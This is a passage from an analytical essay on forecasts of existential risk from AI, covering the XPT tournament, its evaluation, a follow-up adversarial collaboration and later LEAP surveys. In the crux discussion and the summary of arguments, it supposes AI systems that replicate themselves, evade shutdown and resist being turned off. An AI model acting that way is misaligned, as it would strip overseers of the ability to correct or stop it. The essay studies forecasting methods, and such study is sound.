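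Karger and colleagues could reply that a search for confirmation requires ambiguous evidence and a belief that someone cares about defending. Few participants can have cared much about defending their asteroid forecasts. That reply is reasonable, but Bayesians would behave the same way. Strong shared evidence would bring them together on asteroids, and weak evidence would leave them near their different starting points on AI. The results on natural risks therefore fit both models and don't show whether the participants were biased.

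A question with ambiguous evidence and a near resolution date would best distinguish the models. Bayesians with different assumptions should still disagree on such a question, because the evidence would be too weak to make their forecasts converge. If people are reasonable because they expect feedback, their forecasts should be closer. Some of the 45 shorter-run questions may have been like this, but others could be answered fairly well by extending a trend, and agreement on those is no more informative than agreement on asteroids.

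### The Unjournal's evaluation and the published version

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research outside the usual journals, had two unnamed evaluators review the working paper in the summer of 2024. Their reviews are *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). *Deep Analysis* includes their main points and compares the evaluation with both versions of the paper. The AI model Claude wrote it, apparently at The Unjournal's request, and it comes with a warning that nobody has verified it. It is useful mainly for the passages it quotes, less for its guesses about why the paper changed.

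According to the comparison, the evaluation included four criticisms of the statistics: the confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, the organizers had not estimated how far the forecasts depended on one another, they had not carried out statistical inference, and their methods of combining forecasts were not appropriate. The evaluation also raised the possibility that people had stayed close to the earlier estimates the organizers showed them, and that the organizers had not taken enough account of participants who dropped out.

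The way the organizers calculated the confidence intervals helps explain the criticism of them. They used bootstrapping, which for the 88 superforecasters means drawing 88 forecasts at random from their answers, returning each to the pool before drawing the next, and recording the median. A computer repeats this thousands of times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the medians. The interval shows how much the median depends on which people took part. It doesn't reflect each person's own uncertainty or any mistake that they all share.

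Rounding can make the interval look even narrower, as a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out. If the middle 30 of the 88 superforecasters all write exactly 1%, nearly every random draw will have a median of 1%, so the interval will shrink almost to nothing. But they may have written 1% because it is a convenient small number, and might have accepted 0.3% just as readily.

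Several of the strongest proponents of AI risk may have relied on the same teammate's argument, so their forecasts may not have been independent. That matters for the organizers' explanation as much as for the fall in the experts' median. Proponents may also have been influenced by the earlier estimates in the background material. A proponent who saw several figures near 5% there might reasonably have expected superforecasters to stay close to them. He would then have greatly overestimated the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, even if he had not looked for confirming evidence.

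The published version did not resolve these doubts. According to *Deep Analysis*, Karger and colleagues kept the same medians and bootstrapped intervals, added no estimates of dependence, and wrote less about dropout than they had in 2023. A footnote confirms that 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages, and that the relevant analyses include forecasts from participants who dropped out. The organizers also published a replication package, so other researchers can run some of the missing calculations.

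The largest addition was a discussion of the Delphi method, in which experts make anonymous forecasts over several rounds and a coordinator shares their reasons between rounds. Anonymity is meant to let people judge an argument without knowing the status of the person who made it. Karger and colleagues write that Delphi inspired the tournament's design, but that participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage. They now think this "may have been a mistake", because people change their minds more easily in private and when they have not publicly committed to a position. They suggest that a future tournament encourage or require anonymity at all four stages.

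The Unjournal's evaluation may have had little to do with this change. It came out only about three months before the journal accepted the paper, and the journal's own reviewers could easily have asked for the same discussion. *Deep Analysis* also quotes The Unjournal as saying that the authors had not responded to the evaluations in writing.

The passage introduces a second explanation for the lack of movement. Someone who fears looking weak or confused in front of his teammates may keep a forecast that he privately doubts. This differs from looking for confirmation because he may have understood the opposing argument perfectly well. The same fear should also hold people back on short-run questions, where a change of mind is just as public. The movement on training costs is therefore slight evidence against this explanation, and so is the recollection of the participant who knew his teammates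 mostly as anonymous usernames. An organizer could distinguish the two explanations by collecting a private forecast alongside the public one at each stage. If people were only protecting their reputations, their private forecasts would move while their public ones stayed the same.

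## The follow-up experiment with closer engagement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a smaller experiment to find out why the XPT had not produced agreement on AI risk. XPT participants had complained of too many questions and slow written exchanges, so FRI gave 22 people eight weeks to work on one disagreement, with moderators and video calls. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls this an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

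FRI picked the 11 sceptics from XPT participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, written good rationales and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the concerned group, FRI looked for 11 people who would probably put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended the first candidates. FRI then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI.

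The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year. This is slightly broader than the XPT's question about AI extinction.

FRI asked the sceptics to begin by reading a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-hour call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. They also started threads about the main disagreements on the project's forum and stepped in when exchanges there became hostile. The median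 sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In the XPT, participants had to spread their time over at least 15 questions.

### How far the forecasts moved

| | First median | Final median | Raised their forecast | Lowered their forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned (11) | 25% | 20% | 0 | 6 |
| Sceptical (11) | 0.10% | 0.12% | 5 | 4 |

(The table leaves out one sceptic who raised a forecast only to correct a typing error.)

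The gap between the groups' forecasts fell by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. The ratio between them fell from 250 to 167. On a logarithmic scale, that closed about 7% of the gap, compared with about 17% for AI extinction in the XPT. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Everyone in the concerned group who changed their forecast lowered it, but much of this movement had little to do with the sceptics. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts gave this growing attention as the reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans appeared. A fifth now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe,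 and the sixth gave no reason. This is a direct example of news lowering a worried group's forecasts during a debate, and news is also one possible explanation for the fall in the AI experts' median during the XPT.

### Whether the groups understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues consider four explanations for the disagreement. The groups may not have engaged with each other properly, may have expected different things by 2030, may have expected different things in the longer run, or may have had different worldviews that went well beyond AI.

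FRI's best evidence that participants engaged with each other's arguments is that each group could state the other's case. At the end of the project, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants' account of the sceptical case closely matched the sceptics' own. Both accounts included the arguments that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics could explain instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to gather resources and resist shutdown.

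The match was incomplete, however. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results noticed that the sceptics left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that humanity's survival would also require many things to go right. The sceptics were also much more likely than the concerned group to name caution about terrible but unlikely outcomes as one of the best arguments for concern. That argument is a reason to act on a small risk, so someone can accept it completely without raising her forecast.

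Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some thought the other side had misunderstood their arguments or the facts. Rosenberg and colleagues describe their evidence against poor engagement as "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched, and people can repeat an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

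### How to value a crux

To test whether the groups disagreed because they expected different things by 2030, FRI needed cruxes. Participants and staff suggested about 250 ideas. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions on which people spent about ten minutes each, and four on which they spent about an hour. For each question, forecasters estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it was. FRI then calculated the chance of catastrophe they should forecast if the answer was no.

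One of these questions concerned METR, an organization formerly called ARC Evals that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would raise her forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. Her current forecast has to equal the average of her two possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is:

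0.1% = (0.01 × 1%) + (0.99 × forecast if no)

Her forecast must therefore be about 0.09% if the answer is no. She has a 1% chance of moving up by 0.9 percentage points and a 99% chance of moving down by about 0.009, so her expected movement is about 0.018 points (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.009), or roughly 0.02.

This sceptic would become ten times as worried if the evaluators found these abilities, so she isn't necessarily closed-minded. Her expected movement is tiny because she thinks the finding is unlikely and because she starts so low. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of moving to 1% or above, since a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

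Rosenberg and colleagues call this kind of measure the value of information. They calculate it with logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They compare each crux with an imaginary oracle who could say for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The most informative question was worth 5.3% as much as the oracle for the median concerned participant, and 9.5% as much for the median sceptic. The concerned group's figure is equivalent to someone at 25% finding a question with a 20% chance of a yes, and expecting to move to 6.2% after a yes and 29.7% after a no.

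### How much a crux could close the gap

A question can be informative to both sides without reducing their disagreement. FRI therefore also calculated how much the answer to each question would be expected to change the disagreement in each of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The METR question was most often the strongest crux, for 49 pairs if its ten-minute and one-hour versions are counted together. The next table shows the pair in the middle of the ranking for the one-hour version, under FRI's aliases.

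| | Chance of a yes | Forecast of catastrophe now | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptical) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

FRI took the geometric mean of the pair's odds of a yes, which gives a probability of about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by this probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 1.2 points, or 5.35% of the gap, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. By either measure, the best crux was expected to leave about 95% of the disagreement.

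That one point of expected narrowing depends on whose probability one uses. If Yael is right that a yes has a 31.5% chance, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because she can't consistently expect her own forecast to fall. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points. All of the expected narrowing therefore comes from giving some weight to Blake's lower probability.

A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart, because she would become much more worried and his view would hardly change. The gap would narrow only if the answer was no and she became less worried. The question can't resolve as no until its deadline of 31 December 2030, so this crux can't bring them closer together before then.

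### What would change each group's mind

The groups did expect different things by 2030, which is some evidence for the second explanation. For example, the concerned group gave a median chance of 80% that the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release, while the sceptics gave 10%. But the median participant in both groups said that knowing whether this would happen would make no difference to their forecast of catastrophe. The table shows some of the questions that mattered more. Alignment here means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

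| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptical | Forecast if yes: concerned | Forecast if yes: sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their forecasts of catastrophe | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The XPT's median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
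| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people who currently agreed with them would change their minds. The concerned group would become much less worried if alignment researchers changed their minds, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not move at all. One superforecaster in the XPT had similarly discounted an expert from the other side, dismissing Toby Ord's estimate as one philosopher's opinion. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly saw a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign that new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but it also means most sceptics treated alignment researchers' opinions as little or no evidence.

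The same event could also worry some people and reassure others. Some concerned participants thought the METR finding would mean that dangerous AI was closer, while others would be glad that the evaluators had caught it in time. This helps explain why the group's median forecast was still 25% if the answer was yes. Participants were similarly divided about what it would mean if world output grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming, so agreeing on the facts would not settle their disagreement.

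These conditional forecasts may also be unreliable. One question was about two AI disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The concerned participants' median forecast of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. In the hour-long forecasts, one person answered 90% and another 6%. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would not change their forecasts much, but several lowered their forecasts during the project because governments had begun to take notice.

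FRI asked about each crux separately, so several together might explain more of the disagreement than any one of them. Their combined effect would probably be less than the sum of the separate effects, because an AI that can evade shutdown is also more likely to do other worrying things. Pairs also differed greatly. For one sceptic at 1.1% and one concerned participant at 30%, the METR question alone was expected to remove 23% of the disagreement. The result is therefore evidence against short-term expectations being the main reason the typical pair disagreed, but they may explain much more of the disagreement in some pairs.

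FRI also tried to find better cruxes by interviewing people one at a time. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports a study that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, overlapping with both the XPT and the adversarial collaboration. The researchers asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters which events would greatly change their forecasts of extinction from AI, and which later events would matter if those happened. They used the responses to write 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how the answer to each would affect their own forecasts.

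McCaslin and colleagues then compared some of these questions with the AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting sites. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The best of these was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's rights or access to services, for instance by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. It was worth 3.55% as much to the superforecasters as an oracle's answer, while the best popular question, regardless of when it resolved, was worth 0.28%.

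The interviews clearly produced more informative questions than the forecasting sites, at least for these eight people. But the comparison measured how much a question would change the superforecasters' own forecasts, which it can do without narrowing their disagreement with the experts. McCaslin and colleagues also found weak evidence that superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while experts got more from questions about alignment and advanced abilities. The sceptical and concerned groups had differed in a similar way.

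### Agreement about the longer run

The third explanation has more support. Both groups thought that by 2100 AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. When FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never".

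The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Many important tasks might still require people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and robots might improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, for instance because it cost too much. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a broader set of harms that AI might cause over the next thousand years, either by itself or through human misuse. These were extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

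| When AI first causes one of these harms | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median.)

The groups therefore put the total chance of serious harm at 40% and 30%, which is close given how far apart they were on existential catastrophe. Both the broader set of harms and the longer period narrowed the gap. The final forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of 167. Including the broader set of harms with the same deadline reduced the factor to 4.6, and extending the deadline to 3023 reduced it to 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three-quarters of the narrowing came from counting more kinds of harm.

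The groups also feared different outcomes, despite their similar totals. The sceptics' median chance that human misuse of AI would badly lower well-being by 2100 was 4%, twice the concerned group's. For AI intentionally causing extinction by then, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the concerned group's was 12%. The groups could therefore agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about what to prevent first. However, several sceptics stressed that they considered even a 1% risk high, and one thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

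### Different views of the world

Rosenberg and colleagues found that many of the arguments depended on what people considered normal. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that humans would go extinct or that they would survive alongside much smarter AI.

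One concerned participant pointed out that both sides multiplied probabilities but started from opposite defaults, disagreeing about whether extinction or survival requires a long list of conditions. Two people who are equally unsure about each condition can therefore reach opposite conclusions. If extinction requires five independent events, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%, but if survival requires five such events, the probability of extinction is about 97%.

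The groups also differed in what they counted as good evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated. A general difference in outlook would fit the XPT's finding that people who were more worried about AI were also more worried about other risks. But Rosenberg and colleagues did not set out to test these observations.

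One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that nobody knows whether the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only on AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another suggested that the concerned participants have to argue this way because AI has never come close to destroying humanity. A sceptic can point to that historical record, while anyone who expects a break with it has to explain how it would happen.

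A third commenter accepted this but thought it did not help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He thought that if such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence that it isn't good enough. The strength of that evidence depends on how well their accuracy on short-run questions predicts their accuracy on questions about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest running the same kind of experiment on a different subject in future research, and FRI could use it to test the commenters' claims.

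### What the experiment can show about the tournament

The experiment weakens the idea that more time and better-organized discussion would have brought agreement in the XPT. Its participants had hours of guided conversation and could describe most of each other's arguments, but still disagreed by a factor of more than 150. However, the experiment can't show how much difference the closer engagement made, because FRI changed the people, the question, the date and the format all at once and had no comparison group that discussed the question without moderators.

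FRI chose participants who disagreed strongly, which also limits the comparison. An expert with the XPT's final median forecast of 3% would probably have been too worried for the sceptical group and not worried enough for the concerned one, and people in the middle may be easier to persuade than those FRI chose. With only 11 people in each group, one or two people changing their minds could noticeably shift a median.

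Adversarial collaborations elsewhere have had mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in one. When asked whether they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some described studies that had shown when each side's theory held. FRI's participants could not run such studies because the events they disagreed about had not happened. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the groups began with different assumptions and got little new evidence about the future of AI from talking to each other and reading comments.

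## What the resolved questions and later forecasts show

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, on AI progress, nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. (The tournament had 59 questions, but many covered several dates, which the Forecasting Research Institute seems to count separately here.) The institute scored the forecasts in a 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The results give some idea of whether either side should have moved in 2022. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts.

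### Accuracy across all the questions

FRI measures accuracy in standard deviations, which lets it compare results on questions as different as the price of hydrogen and an AI test score. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had almost the same accuracy. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a forecaster who is 0.18 standard deviations above average beats 57% of the others.

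Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The no-change rule scored well because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. It would keep scoring well until the first catastrophe, so success on such questions is a poor test of anyone's judgement about extinction.

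The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy by more than five times the difference between the best and worst groups. Participants in any group would therefore usually have been more accurate on these questions if they had moved towards the median. This supports the organizers' hope that each side would learn from the other. However, a median helps most when people make different mistakes, and it can't correct an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction, as happened on AI.

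### The AI questions

The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to four outcomes that happened.

| Test | What it measures | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solving problems from school mathematics competitions | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Answering multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
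| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | Solving problems set for the world's best school-age mathematicians | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI systems have since gone well past these levels.

One unlikely event doesn't prove a forecast wrong, since events with a 9% chance should happen about one time in 11. Four such events together are stronger evidence of error, but these four were not independent, because faster progress in language models would have raised all four results. If they were so closely linked that the Olympiad result could only have come with the other three, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 2.3% chance of all four results, and the experts' figures 8.6%. That favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of nearly four. If the outcomes were independent, the factor would be about 65.

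The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. If the two groups' views were the only options, someone who had thought them equally likely to be right about the pace of AI should now be about 79% confident in the experts' view. But the experts also gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance, so a forecaster who expected even faster progress would have beaten both groups.

Some evidence of this kind of error already existed in 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests including MATH. Actual performance on MATH fell in the far upper tail of their forecasts. One XPT team's rationale mentioned similar errors in the Hypermind tournament, although that warning is easier to recognize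 now than it would have been then, among millions of words of discussion.

The participants also misjudged how much computation a dollar would buy. By 2023, the best estimate of this amount was already outside the XPT's 90% confidence interval, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. An earlier forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra was also wrong, but closer.

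On AI progress, the superforecasters had good reason to move towards the experts, but the experts had reason to move further away from the superforecasters. A compromise between their starting positions would have made the superforecasters' forecasts more accurate and the experts' less accurate, as happened in the discussion of spending on training runs.

### Why the experts did not come out ahead

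The experts gave the AI outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, yet the two groups were equally accurate overall. AI benchmarks made up only a small part of the 38 questions, and the experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology.

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $7.50 | $3.50 | $4.50 |
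| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in tonnes | 10,000 | 600,000 | 320,000 |

Both groups expected too much progress on carbon capture, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters. The experts may simply have been more optimistic about technology generally, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. If so, knowledge of AI explains less of their accuracy on AI than it seems to. But the climate experts and the AI experts were mostly different people, so the AI experts may still have known something that the superforecasters missed.

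FRI's summary of the results compares types of forecaster rather than the tournament's four stages, so its figures do not show whether people became more accurate after discussion. Any such comparison would have to rely on the few participants who answered the short-run questions both early and late.

### Short-run accuracy and fear of extinction

FRI found no consistent relationship between participants' short-run accuracy and their forecasts of risk by 2100. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median forecasts. The correlations between accuracy and the various long-run risk forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had been the most or least worried, the other participants would have had a reason to follow them.

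FRI's result is evidence against a strong link between skill and worry about AI in either direction, but a weak link could easily have gone undetected. Thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of skill, and noise makes correlations look smaller than they are. If the true correlation were 0.2 and luck accounted for half of the variation in accuracy scores, the expected measured correlation would be 0.2 × √0.5, or 0.14. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation would need to be about 0.15 to reach statistical significance.

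The accuracy scores also combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen and nuclear weapons. On the AI questions alone, the more worried group did better. This is some reason to take the experts' concern more seriously, but the groups differed in so many ways that their average scores can't show whether judging AI's progress accurately makes a person more worried.

A superforecaster who fully accepted that she had been wrong about the pace of AI might still not raise her extinction forecast much. When FRI asked participants after the tournament to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median rose only to 1%. The ratio between the groups' forecasts shrank, but the difference grew from 1.8 to 5 percentage points. High scores on four tests are also much weaker evidence than the arrival of AGI would be.

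A gold medal in mathematics is some evidence about an AI's capabilities, but little evidence about its goals. The result would hardly matter to someone who already thought a hostile AI could be capable enough to cause extinction, but it would matter more to a participant who had relied on the argument that language models would soon stop improving.

### What waiting can settle

Tetlock usually tests a forecast by defining the event, setting a deadline and waiting to see whether it happens. Harford points out in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that this method is unsatisfactory when the event is human extinction.

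Humanity's survival would also be weak evidence about which group was right. The AI experts gave humanity a 97% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%. If AI has not caused human extinction by then, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of 99.62/97, or about 1.03. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right would become only 50.7% confident in the superforecasters. For the 2030 extinction forecasts, the factor is only about 1.0002.

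This is why FRI hoped that short-run accuracy would help identify the people whose long-run forecasts deserved more trust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes extending that approach to distant questions as an open problem. It recommends tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away, which could at least show whose AI forecasts are reliable over that period.

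*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its two writers republished in 2026, argues that governments should not act on such forecasts at all. The writers object that estimates of extinction from AI come from no validated model or method, so a government could not properly justify using them to restrict people's freedom. They do not object to forecasting in general, and one of them advises FRI on a later survey.

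In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger answers that officials rely on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. Officials who hold a hearing on AI risk already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, and publishing a number lets people see where they disagree. He compares the project to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison is a good argument for recording what people believe, but inflation forecasts can be checked against actual inflation every year. The XPT results support the essay on one point, since short-run accuracy gives no clear reason to prefer either 3% or 0.38%. But they don't show that a government would do better by assuming the risk is zero.

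The next group of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts' view of AI timelines by a factor of nine if he does, but the superforecasters' by a factor of less than 1.1 if he doesn't. FRI also plans to check whether people whose forecasts are accurate over five to eight years hold different views about extinction. That period is much closer in length to the one in dispute, though still only about a tenth of it.

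### What experts and superforecasters have predicted since

FRI has not published a new round of the XPT with the same people and questions. Its largest later source of forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Unlike the XPT, LEAP does not include months of team debate.

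LEAP asked its panellists in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how the estimates changed among panellists who answered both times.

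| Average expected level | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups moved up, and the superforecasters moved further. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction had instead moved away from the experts'. Nine months of events may have narrowed the disagreement on this question, which months of argument had not done. Most people still changed little. About 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one.

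The scale measures importance, not danger, so greater agreement that AI will matter does not show agreement that it could kill everyone. A superforecaster could move AI from level 7 to level 8 because she expected it to cure diseases. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

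The groups also gave similar forecasts for when AGI would arrive. FRI defined AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming the panellists did agree by then, the median year forecast for that agreement was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

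Multiplying the LEAP superforecasters' figures gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, whereas the XPT superforecasters' conditional forecasts implied only about a 23% chance by 2070. This suggests that superforecasters now expect AGI sooner, but the two groups and the definitions differ, and both calculations are rough. LEAP's question is also about what panellists will later agree on. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected to how it presented another question that depended on panellists' judgement.

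The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on another measure. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median superforecaster expected this to reach eight hours by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. For the end of 2026, the superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the experts' was 3.4, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was still below both medians, but the panellists may again have underestimated progress.

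### Later forecasts of catastrophe

LEAP's next survey, in May and June 2026, used the XPT's threshold for catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' median forecasts of an AI catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress. Slow progress means that AI would be a capable assistant to human workers, while rapid progress means that by 2030 it would match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table compares these forecasts with the XPT's.

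| Chance of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress, 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress, 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

For 2100, the LEAP experts' two forecasts are almost as far apart as those of the XPT's superforecasters and experts. The XPT gap may partly reflect superforecasters expecting slower progress than experts did, but this can't explain all of it, because the two groups still disagreed about extinction when both assumed AGI by 2070.

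The LEAP experts seem less worried than the XPT's AI experts, whose forecast for 2100 was 12%. The LEAP experts' overall forecast should lie between 2% and 10%, unless they think an intermediate rate of progress would be more dangerous than either extreme. The XPT attracted many effective altruists and people already working on existential risk, while LEAP drew on a wider range of occupations, so the difference does not mean that experts have become less worried since 2022. FRI's summary gives no matching superforecaster medians, so we can't use it to calculate a new gap between experts and superforecasters.

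It does give both groups' forecasts for a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. Unlike in the XPT, the superforecasters were the more worried group, so their low forecasts of extinction need not come from a belief that AI is harmless. Much of the argument is about what would happen between a disaster that kills 50 people and one that kills a tenth of humanity, about 16 million times as many. Some LEAP panellists expected early disasters to lead to protective laws before AI could kill on the larger scale.

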